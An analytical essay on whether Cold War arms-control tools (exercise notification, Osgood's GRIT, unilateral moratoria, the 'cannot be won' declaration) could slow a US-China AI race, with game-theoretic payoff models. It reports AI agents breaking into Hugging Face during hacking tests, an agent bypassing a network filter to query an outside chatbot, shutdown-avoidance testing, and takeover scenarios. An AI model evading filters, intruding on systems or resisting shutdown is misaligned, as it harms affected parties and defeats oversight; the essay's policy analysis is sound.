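McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests reciprocal risk reduction as a practical starting point for the great powers on AI safety. The Stockholm negotiators had soldiers in mind, so testing their rules against AI is an inference. During the period when the rules worked, they did so because inspectors could count troops and tanks, a division could not exercise without leaving its barracks, and a government lost little by revealing the date and size of an exercise.

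Training runs, in which developers build a new model, come closest to meeting those conditions. Developers measure a run's size in arithmetic operations. The largest runs keep huge numbers of chips busy for weeks or months, so a company knows about them well in advance and could list them in a calendar and give 42 days' notice. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, already requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training passes 10^25 operations.

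Counting the operations used to train a model is less informative than counting soldiers. Developers get more out of the same number of operations as methods improve, so a threshold that covers every dangerous model one year may miss some the next. Developers can also improve a model after its main training. Satellites cannot check the count, since a data centre looks the same from outside whatever it is doing. A company could also split its work into several runs below the threshold, as a general can split a military exercise.

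A more fundamental difference is that a training run leaves its owner with a new model, whereas a military exercise leaves the balance of forces unchanged. A rival can learn from the announcement of an exercise that the activity it sees is harmless, but the announcement of a training run warns it that the model it worries about is coming. It might respond by starting a larger run of its own. Notice would reassure more if it came with a limit, or with a description of the safeguards the developer would have in place before the run began.

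Model tests have no outward sign. Governments could count the tests a laboratory runs, but the number would be a poor measure of how thorough they were. The best precedent is the practice of inviting observers to military exercises. A laboratory could let foreign experts watch agreed tests for loss of control, such as whether a model tries to avoid being shut down, without giving them the model. The host would still choose what to show, as Soviet officers did. Letting the visitors choose the tests would provide stronger evidence, but it would also reveal more about the model.

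Internal deployment, in which a company uses a model in its own work before or without releasing it, fits the Stockholm rules worst. The company could count the running copies and list their permissions, but outsiders cannot see any of this. Internal deployment can start at any time, with no launch or troop movement to reveal it. Disclosure would be risky because it could show a rival how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Yet a loss of control could begin during internal deployment, before any outsider knows that the model exists. A modest rule would require notice after a model has acted outside its permissions. The AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could carry roughly this kind of notice.

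The governments at Stockholm could promise to announce their military exercises because they controlled their armies. McNamara points out that private companies drive AI development and that the US government has less control over them than it has over nuclear weapons. Before the US government could promise China 42 days' notice of a training run, it would need a law requiring American companies to notify it first.

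## Can one side's restraint draw out the other's?

The governments at Stockholm bargained for more than two and a half years before any of them had to give notice of an exercise. A government can also hold back first, without an agreement, and see whether its rival follows. The American psychologist Charles Osgood set out a procedure for this in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it GRIT, for "Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction", and hoped it would reverse the arms race.

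Gorbachev's unilateral troop cuts of 1988 are a poor test of Osgood's idea, because the Soviet government was abandoning the rivalry. Osgood had in mind two sides that distrust each other and expect to keep competing, which is closer to the position of the United States and China.

### Osgood's procedure

An American magazine, Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), reprinted six of Osgood's rules. The nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn describes others, in an article for the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) and again ten years later (Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*). Together they give roughly this sequence:

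1. Announce a conciliatory step in public before taking it, as part of a declared policy of reducing tension.
2. Take the step without waiting for the rival to agree.
3. Keep it small and reversible enough that the rival cannot exploit it to dangerous effect, but large enough that the rival cannot miss it.
4. Invite the rival to take a step of its own choosing. When tension is high, a specific demand is likely to look excessive.
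5. If the rival responds, take a somewhat larger step. If it does not, continue with small ones for a considerable time, in science or trade as well as arms.
6. If the rival does something hostile, respond firmly enough to show that restraint is not weakness, but leave room for further progress.

The last rule works only for a state that has kept the means to retaliate, so GRIT depends on deterrence even though it is meant to make deterrence less necessary. Osgood also told governments to persist despite hostile events elsewhere, much as the Palme Commission later argued against linking arms talks to other disputes.

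Tit-for-tat is a simpler strategy than GRIT for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's last move. This works well if both players start by cooperating. If both are already defecting, they keep defecting, since each copies the other. A player using GRIT tries to break this pattern by cooperating for several rounds despite the losses, and tells the rival what it is doing.

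An invented example shows when those losses are worth accepting. Suppose two rivals score 1 point each per round if both arm and 3 each if both hold back, but a side that holds back alone scores 0. A side that holds back alone for three rounds loses 3 points compared with arming. If the rival then joins in, that side gains 2 points a round, or 40 over the next twenty rounds, so the attempt is worth making if the chance of success is above 3/40, or 7.5%. If holding back alone scores −20 instead, the side loses 63 points over three rounds, more than the 40 it could gain, and the attempt is a mistake even if success is certain. This is why Osgood wanted the first steps to be small.

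### Laboratory games

Psychologists tested GRIT by having people play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a simulated opponent. Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, classified 87 people as cooperators or competitors and had each play 30 rounds. For the first ten rounds, the opponent cooperated half the time. For the next ten, it used GRIT, tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation. Both groups responded cooperatively only to GRIT, so even the cooperators did not reciprocate unconditional cooperation.

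The experimenters' version of GRIT combined conciliation with some retaliation. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978), the opponent stated its general intention, announced particular choices in advance, and sometimes retaliated when the other side took advantage. The study tested its strategies against 32 groups as well as 32 individuals, which is useful because governments decide in groups. *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979) also included some retaliation, and varied whether its 96 subjects chose before, after or at the same time as the opponent. In another laboratory game, players cooperated more at first with an opponent that had retaliated equally before it turned conciliatory. The effect wore off, presumably because the opponent never punished anyone who exploited its promises.

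Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed experiments of this kind and studies of relations between states. He concluded that general reciprocity, combined with unilateral initiatives to break out of mutual competition, usually wins an adversary's cooperation. The experiments took place under very favourable conditions. Players could see every move, the opponent using GRIT did what it had announced, and a player who trusted unwisely lost only a few points.

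### Kennedy's speech

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy announced in a speech at American University that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Some people thought it useless to talk of peace until Soviet leaders became more enlightened, and Kennedy replied, "I hope they do. I believe we can help them do it."

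The Soviet authorities stopped jamming Voice of America so that people could hear the speech, and *Pravda* and *Izvestia* printed it in full. Five days later Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days of the speech the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and within about six weeks they completed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. In the following months each announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for bombs, and pulled some troops back from the front lines in Central Europe. According to Bunn, officials consulted each other informally about these steps but did not negotiate them in detail or verify them.

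By the autumn the exchange was stalling. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni studied it in *The Kennedy Experiment*, which Clinton St. Quarterly quotes. He found that the critics' warnings had not come true, but Washington had not foreseen that Moscow would offer initiatives of its own, which the administration had to match or spoil the new mood. The administration also worried that the public's hopes were running too high, and it faced West German objections and a coming election year. Bunn thinks Etzioni missed further initiatives under Lyndon Johnson.

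Supporters of GRIT cite this case most readily, and it fits the procedure well. It is less certain that Kennedy was following it. Bunn writes in the Belfer Center article that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech.

Soviet leaders may also have been unusually receptive to the speech. A writer in The New York Review of Books attributes the test ban to the shock of the missile crisis and to Khrushchev's need to escape the cost of the arms race. Neither side gave up much, because both could keep testing underground. The episode shows that two frightened governments can move quickly once one goes first, but it is weaker evidence that going first can change the mind of a government that wants to keep competing.

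### The test moratorium that Washington did not match

Gorbachev followed Osgood's rules more persistently than Kennedy had needed to. In July 1985 he announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. He renewed the moratorium four times, but the United States carried out more than 20 tests during the 19 months it lasted. He ended it after an American test in February 1987.

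In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, Bidgood and Revill (2026) reconstruct why the Reagan administration refused to join Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests. Officials thought the offer was propaganda, partly because Gorbachev wrote to Reagan only a day before announcing it publicly. Jack Matlock, later the American ambassador in Moscow, called this "typical Soviet procedure when no agreement is expected". Officials also remembered the moratorium that began in 1958. According to an account from the Hoover Institution, Khrushchev ended it in 1961 with a series of tests that included the largest nuclear explosion ever.

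The timing also made the offer unattractive. The United States was building a new generation of nuclear weapons, while the Soviet programme had slowed. Some American officials believed Moscow had rushed through an unusually large number of tests just before it stopped. Reagan told reporters, "They don't have any more to do." On this view, a mutual halt would have prevented the United States from catching up. His officials also suspected the moratorium was aimed at his missile-defence programme. A Soviet document prepared for the Reykjavik summit suggests they were at least partly right.

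Washington responded by inviting Soviet experts to measure a nuclear test in Nevada. The administration rushed to announce the invitation before Gorbachev made his statement, and the Soviet news agency TASS dismissed it as a distraction. Within about a day, both governments had made conciliatory offers, and each regarded the other's as a stunt.

The moratorium did have some effect. American and Soviet experts met six times between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss testing, and in 1988 the two governments began measuring explosions at each other's test sites. Two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of tests came into force in 1990. Alan Collins, in a study of GRIT that Bidgood and Revill quote, argues that Soviet persistence began to wear down Western distrust. This is plausible, but the moratorium's effect is hard to separate from the effects of everything else Gorbachev was doing,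 such as letting inspectors in under the Stockholm agreement.

### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2012) describes how crews at an air base in North Dakota taxied their B-1 bombers away from the alert area the next morning. By that evening, for the first time in over 30 years, no American bomber was on alert, although the Soviet government had not yet replied.

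On 5 October, Gorbachev matched most of Bush's steps, took 503 long-range missiles off alert and announced another moratorium on nuclear tests. Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, each added further measures in January 1992. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear dangers, estimates that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons. Koch notes in a later policy brief that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994.

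Bush was worried about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons after a failed coup in August, and he wanted to save money. These concerns mattered more to him than winning Moscow's trust. He was prepared to go ahead even if the Soviet Union did nothing. He also ignored Osgood's advice about demands, giving Moscow a detailed list of the steps he hoped it would take.

Sokov and Potter write in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that the two governments acted faster by making less durable promises. The promises had no legal force and came with no inspections or exchange of data. Moscow proposed a verifiable treaty on tactical weapons, but Washington was not prepared to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon collapsed. No treaty limits those weapons today.

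### Why 1991 went better than 1985

Gorbachev's first moratorium on nuclear tests did not persuade the United States to stop its own. Six years later he declared another, almost identical one, which helped prompt members of Congress to introduce a bill suspending American tests for a year. Bush signed the bill in October 1992, and the United States has observed a moratorium ever since.

Bidgood and Revill point to several things that had changed by 1991. Both countries had largely finished modernising their nuclear forces. The Gulf War had shown how much the United States could do with precise conventional weapons. Bush and Gorbachev had known each other since 1985, and Bush sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before going on television. Because these changes happened together, comparing a few cases cannot show which mattered most.

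The best explanation is probably that the weapons were losing value and had started to look like a burden to both governments. The US Navy already wanted to take nuclear Tomahawk missiles off its surface ships, and a Soviet official estimated that the October measures would save about 11 billion roubles.

Bidgood and Revill recommend steps that require a real sacrifice and are hard to reverse, because steps that sacrifice little look insincere. Osgood wanted steps small and reversible enough to be safe. These aims conflict when the weapon is valuable. Reagan could dismiss Gorbachev's 1985 testing moratorium because Gorbachev could have ended it at any time, but an irreversible step would have been dangerous if Washington had exploited it. In 1991 the weapons were losing their value, so each side could make a large and convincing gesture at little risk.

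Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in November 1969 is a more troubling precedent, because the work took place in laboratories. Nixon's advisers thought the weapons had little military use. The United States destroyed its stocks, converted its facilities and invited the Soviet health minister to visit one. The renunciation helped produce the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, on paper a better result than either nuclear case achieved. But the head of Georgi Arbatov's institute later said that the Soviet military would not have believed the Americans whatever proof they offered. The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly continued a large weapons programme, as Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

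### The AI pauses of 2026

Frontier AI in 2026 is more like American nuclear weapons in 1985 than in 1991, because developers expect the next model to be worth more than the last. Pausing would therefore mean giving up a lot, and a company that is behind may suspect that a pause would lock in the leader's advantage.

Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, and under its new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The condition is understandable, since a company with a comfortable lead risks less by stopping, but it leaves Anthropic with no commitment to pause first when the race is close.

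Accidents prompted the pauses that followed. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins by its own models, halted outside tests of their hacking skills and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. It announced this on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September an OpenAI agent got around a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet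 curbs*.

These pauses look more like repairs than signals to a rival. OpenAI announced its August pause after it had begun, whereas Osgood wanted the announcement to come first. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* that OpenAI said in September it would resume when it was confident of its safeguards. Under that condition, a competitor's restraint would not change the length of the pause. A company that stops a dangerous process for its own purposes may still be behaving well, but it gives others little reason to reciprocate.

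A rival also could not easily have checked, because outsiders had to rely on what the companies said about their own training. In 1985 American seismologists could detect most Soviet nuclear tests from far away, but the US government still did not trust the Soviet moratorium on testing.

Competitors that stopped in response are hard to find. On 30 September, days after OpenAI announced its second pause, Google unveiled a new frontier model, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. The launch is weak evidence that Google ignored the pause, since it must have trained the model earlier. A company could also have slowed its training without saying so, but an unannounced pause cannot encourage others to follow.

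The closest thing to a GRIT exchange concerned openness. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* embedding independent evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of development within the industry, and then cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion*. Three days after the essay, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

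Amodei's offer followed several of Osgood's rules. It was public, fairly safe for Anthropic, and drew a matching promise almost at once. But the promise was to admit evaluators, and neither company had to slow down to keep it. If the evaluators can see which training runs are under way, they could later confirm that a company had paused, which would make a pause a much more useful signal to other companies.

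### From companies to governments

An agreement between Amodei and Altman cannot commit the United States. If OpenAI paused, a Chinese official would still see Google and Anthropic carrying on and hear President Trump say that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in September. The official could reasonably conclude that one American company had a problem and that American policy had not changed.

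Beijing's known agreements with Washington that month were for a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, neither of which requires anyone to slow down. If Chinese leaders believe that their laboratories are behind, they can object to a mutual pause as Reagan did in 1985, and American officials can do the same in any area where China is ahead.

Earlier attempts at unilateral restraint by the United States and China are only mildly encouraging. In 2022 the Biden administration promised not to conduct tests in which a direct-ascent missile destroys a satellite and scatters debris. Scores of countries supported the initiative, but by mid-2023 neither China nor Russia had. China has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The arms control scholar Tong Zhao, in a contribution to Bidgood and Revill, urges other governments to ask Beijing what would make that promise credible rather than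 dismiss it. There has been one small success on AI itself. The Biden administration committed itself to keeping humans in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed the principle. Neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine, so the commitment required little of them, and neither can verify that the other is complying.

A government that wanted to try GRIT on frontier AI would therefore do better to start with a step that gives up less than a pause would. The United States could announce that it will publish a technical account of every serious loss-of-control incident at an American laboratory within 30 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and invite China to do something comparable. If China responded, the next step might be to let Chinese experts watch an agreed safety test, much as Reagan invited Soviet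 experts to Nevada. Each step would give the other side some information even if that side did not reciprocate. But neither government could tell how many incidents the other had left out.

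## Could an AI race be declared unwinnable, as nuclear war was?

A government that is not ready to pause could still say publicly that it expects nobody to win the race. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made a similar declaration about nuclear war at their first summit, in Geneva, agreeing in a joint statement dated 21 November 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France repeated the sentence on 3 January 2022, according to a report published that year by the Olof Palme International Center, International Peace Bureau and International Trade Union Confederation.

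### What the sentence changed

Reagan and Gorbachev's joint statement that a nuclear war cannot be won did not stop any weapons programme. Reagan continued with missile defence and nuclear tests, and the INF Treaty took two more years of bargaining, so the statement seems to deserve little credit for the treaty. Its effect was probably narrower, in that an official in either capital who wanted to plan for victory in a nuclear war then had to contradict his own leader.

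Seven weeks after the five leaders repeated the sentence, Russia invaded Ukraine. In the same report, the three organisations complain of nuclear threats and rapidly rising military spending. None of this strictly broke the declaration, since nobody fought a nuclear war. Nuclear threats even rely on the declaration being true, because they frighten people who expect such a war to be a disaster for everyone.

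Reagan and Gorbachev gave up hope of winning a nuclear war but kept competing over the weapons for it. A declaration about AI would have to go further. Hunter Ash, a critic of restraint quoted in the 2026 forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them. Ash does not fear an AI catastrophe himself, but he argues that in the view of those who do, superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) is different, because making it and "firing" it are the same action. That is a little too strong, since a laboratory could train a system and keep it switched off. But if the argument is roughly right, governments could not call an AI race unwinnable and keep building, as they did with missiles.

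### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the most careful case that a race would defeat its own purpose. It responds to proposals for a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

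For the sake of argument, they accept two of the racers' assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments care most about survival and understand what superintelligence could do. They argue that anyone who believes both has reason to fear the race at every stage.

The first danger is war. If Chinese leaders believed that an American project would end their ability to retaliate, they might attack data centres or chip factories before it was finished, hoping to keep the fighting limited. The United States could avoid this risk if China had not noticed what was at stake, but then there would be no race. It could try to keep the project secret, but the power consumption and the movements of well-known researchers would reveal it. China might also hold back because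 it thought it was winning, but then the race would be so close that the Americans would have no time to spare for safety. Chinese spies could erase the American lead by stealing the model, and preventing the theft would give China more reason to attack.

Even if the United States finished building a system that could defeat the armies of the great powers, no army could stop that system if its makers lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman add that an advantage can be decisive only if it arrives too fast for others to copy, which is when safety researchers would have the least time to work. If the makers kept control, they could overpower everyone else in their own country too. In a shorter version of the argument, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Katzke and Futerman ask how courts would enforce a ruling against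 the people who ran such a system.

This argument works well against people who hold both assumptions, which is all Katzke and Futerman claim. It has little force against someone who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, and wants America to lead for ordinary commercial reasons. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

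They also take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but that probability matters in their own example. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build one and dominate if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it, even though they accept that it might kill everyone. Restraint becomes attractive only if something lowers the risk of Chinese dominance.

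### "No winners"

Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In January 2025, he and the technology entrepreneur Alvin Graylin published an essay in MIT Technology Review attacking the idea of an arms race. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, they argued that the Chinese company DeepSeek had nearly matched American models with far less computing power. Later that year, Triolo wrote in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that nobody could win the race but it already had many losers.

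Most of the losses he lists are ordinary. He estimates that American export controls have cost chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars, and says China's retaliation over rare earths will force Western countries to rebuild their supply chains. Excluding China has also held up international work on AI safety. His worst case involves Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are made. If Beijing believed American companies were nearing AGI with those chips, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not.

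Triolo and "The Manhattan Trap", by Katzke and Futerman, support the same slogan with premises that don't fit together well. "The Manhattan Trap" assumes that the winner would gain decisive power and argues that this power would ruin the winner. Triolo calls that advantage hypothetical and thinks belief in it makes governments dangerous. If he is right that China can keep pace, coming second is not so bad, and the best policy might be to relax. A US president could agree with him that nobody will dominate through AI and still see no reason to stop building it.

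### The case that somebody wins

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known statement of the opposing view in 2024. He expected superintelligence to give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and feared that a country a few months behind might never catch up. He thought a treaty would be unstable because each side could break out of it too easily. The same year, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote of an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the kind of superiority they had when the Soviet Union fell. He was more favourable to competition then than in 2026, when he called for pacing.

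President Trump has described the AI race as winnable, whereas the 1985 declaration said that nuclear war could not be won. "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period," he told reporters in July 2026, in remarks that Thomas Greminger quotes in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). In September he wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

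Rendall and colleagues reply that at most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. They also give reasons to doubt that the winner's advantage would be decisive. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others expect spies to shorten any lead. But Rendall and colleagues do not think anyone knows whether the advantage would be decisive. They compare people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

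Aschenbrenner also calls the control of AI systems much smarter than humans "an unsolved technical problem". Brakel (2024), in *Panda vs. Eagle*, argues that this undermines the case for racing, because a race is worth running only if someone can win it. Aschenbrenner could reply that the problem may still be solvable, and that a small enough risk might be worth taking. How small the risk would have to be depends on the value of each outcome.

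### The race in numbers

An invented game makes the dispute more precise. Two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6. If one races alone and keeps control, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race and nothing goes wrong, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5. A catastrophe costs both of them 30, whoever caused it. Let q be the risk of catastrophe if one country races, and Q the risk if both do. The expected results are:

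- both hold back: 6
- race alone: 10(1 − q) − 30q = 10 − 40q
- hold back alone: 0(1 − q) − 30q = −30q
- both race: 5(1 − Q) − 30Q = 5 − 35Q

If q is 5% and Q is 10%, a country gets 10 − 2 = 8 from racing alone, −1.5 from holding back alone, 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 if both race, and 6 if both hold back. Racing is therefore the better choice whether the rival holds back (8 rather than 6) or races (1.5 rather than −1.5). Both countries race and get 1.5 each, although each would get 6 if both held back.

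| Risk (q, Q) | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Both hold back | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10% | 8 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 6 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 20%, 30% | 2 | −6 | −5.5 | 6 | Do what the rival does |
| 20%, 40% | 2 | −6 | −9 | 6 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

The first row is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The second is an assurance game, also called a Stag Hunt, and its outcomes rank in the same order as in Jervis's version. In the third row, each country would hold back even without an agreement, because joining a race already under way makes its own destruction much more likely.

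Two thresholds separate the rows. If the rival holds back, holding back is the best reply when 10 − 40q is less than 6, which means q must be above 10%. If the rival races, holding back is the best reply only if a second racer adds enough danger: Q − q must exceed (1 − q)/7, which is about 11 percentage points when q is 20%. A government could therefore believe that the race is extremely dangerous and still join it, if it thought its own entry would add little to the danger.

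Whether a second country's entry into the race matters depends on how a catastrophe would happen. If each country's project could go wrong independently, two projects with a 20% risk each would produce at least one disaster 36% of the time, which is enough to make restraint the best choice. If the first superintelligence would prevent any other from being built, a second racer adds danger only by making both sides hurry.

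In the second row, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman make the same point more generally, arguing that checks on a treaty could be far from perfect because a government can tolerate more doubt about its rival when the race is more frightening. But the threshold depends on how bad losing is. If the loser gets −10 instead of 0, as someone who fears subjugation might insist, a shared race is worth 0 on average before the risk of catastrophe, and the required chance rises from one in nine to five in nine. Aschenbrenner's fear of coming second therefore makes the necessary trust much harder to get, though it doesn't turn the game back into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

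### What other models assume

The formal study of AI races began with Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, competing teams choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. Teams may take more risks when they know more about each other's progress, which counts against some kinds of openness. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) points out that a catastrophe in this model can't be worse than losing to the most hostile possible rival. A team that fears defeat as much as catastrophe has little reason to hold back when the race is close.

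*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. The first to build AGI gets A, the other gets B, and both lose c if either chooses the faster pace. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival speeds up has a chance x, below one half, of coming first. Speeding up against a rival at the normal pace therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If this gain is more than c, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and if it is less, both countries can stably agree to keep to the normal pace.

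Restraint is never the best choice against a racing rival in that model, because the loss is the same whether one country speeds up or both do. This corresponds to setting Q equal to q in the invented game. Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Cooperation is then easier if AGI is probably distant and careful development brings better returns in the meantime. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), like their study, was published by the American research organisation RAND. It finds that risks which accumulate over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

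Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe has to be. They measure its cost, C, in units of the gain from winning safely. A country that races has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins (s = 0.85, where s is the chance of staying safe). W runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much better it is to win than to lose. The speed gained by racing is B = (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. For two evenly matched countries, their conditions become:

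- hold back if the rival does: C ≥ ½ · W/(1 − s) · (1 − e^−B) − 1
- hold back even if the rival races: C ≥ ½ · sW/(1 − s) · (e^B − 1) − 1

If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1, mutual restraint becomes stable when a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, and each country would hold back alone when it is about 8.9 times as bad. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can be sure that a sprint would succeed. If one country is well ahead, it may prefer to be careful while the country behind races, since cutting corners is its only chance of winning.

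The model overstates the appeal of restraint, so these low thresholds are less encouraging than they look. In the equations, a country that "pauses" can still build superintelligence first, and does so with perfect safety. That describes careful development better than a moratorium. A country that really stopped would give up the chance to be first, so it would need to be more frightened than these thresholds imply.

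*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has the simplest rule because it sets the value of mutual restraint at zero. If a catastrophe is k times as bad as winning is good, restraint can be stable once the risk of catastrophe is above 1/(1 + k). When the two are equally large, the threshold is 50%, which is Ash's figure. It falls to 10% if the catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The threshold therefore depends on k, which nobody can measure. One commenter on the post pointed out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will defeat ageing might value winning very highly.

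### How large is the risk?

The estimates fall on both sides of the 10% line in the invented game. Roussel and colleagues report that median expert forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%. But in a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad. Among the heads of AI companies, Amodei and Elon Musk have given figures of 10% or more, according to the same forum post. Sam Altman has said only that the risk is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that it is probably not negligible.

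None of these numbers is quite q, because the researchers were estimating what would happen in the world they expected, including any racing and regulation. A government deciding whether to race needs to know how much its own choice would add, and surveys rarely measure that.

During the Manhattan Project, some feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Physicists calculated the danger before the first test and found that it was small. AI researchers have no equivalent calculation for superintelligence. They have arguments, laboratory experiments and, since 2026, some real break-ins by AI agents, but someone who thinks the risk is 5% and someone who thinks it is 20% can both look at this evidence without changing their estimates.

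Roussel and colleagues think opinion is moving towards restraint. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, polls of the American public, the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the network of government safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence that more people are worried, but weaker evidence that the people who would decide are moving towards restraint, since American leaders have kept talking about victory.

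Opinion in Beijing is also divided. In 2024, Brakel named a science minister and the director of a state-backed AGI programme as opponents of restraint. Brakel's examples of people warning of danger included a Turing Award winner whom Xi Jinping had praised. In July 2026, Xi called for measures to prevent AI risks. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. This is encouraging, but it could change quickly if China's leaders came to share Trump's view of the prize.

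### When the two sides disagree

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for later work. In the invented game, this assumption matters a great deal. Suppose Washington holds the more optimistic beliefs in the first row of the table and Beijing holds those in the second (the names could be swapped). Washington races whatever Beijing does. If Beijing knows this, it races too, even though it expects a disaster, because it expects −5.5 from racing and −6 from holding back.

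If Beijing believes the third row instead, it holds back. Washington then races alone and expects 8, while Beijing expects −6. Because the more frightened government gives way, each has a reason to hide its fear. This is a serious problem for any declaration, because a leader who admits that the race terrifies him may lead his rival to think it is safe to race.

In a third, more hopeful case, both governments believe the second row, but each sees only a 10% chance that the other will hold back. Restraint is then worth 0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.8, and racing is worth 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 5.5 = −4.75. Racing is slightly better, so both race, and each takes the other's racing as proof that it was right to. If a joint statement raised each government's estimate to 50%, restraint would be worth 0 and racing −1.75, and both would hold back even though their beliefs about AI had not changed.

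### What would a signature prove?

Abraham and colleagues call the missing ingredient "common knowledge", meaning that each side knows the danger, knows that the other knows it, and so on. A public statement by two leaders is a good way to create common knowledge of a belief they already hold. Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, thinks a shared perception of threat may be enough to get Washington and Beijing to negotiate. That is plausible, but the second row of the table shows that two governments can both fear the race and still take part in it.

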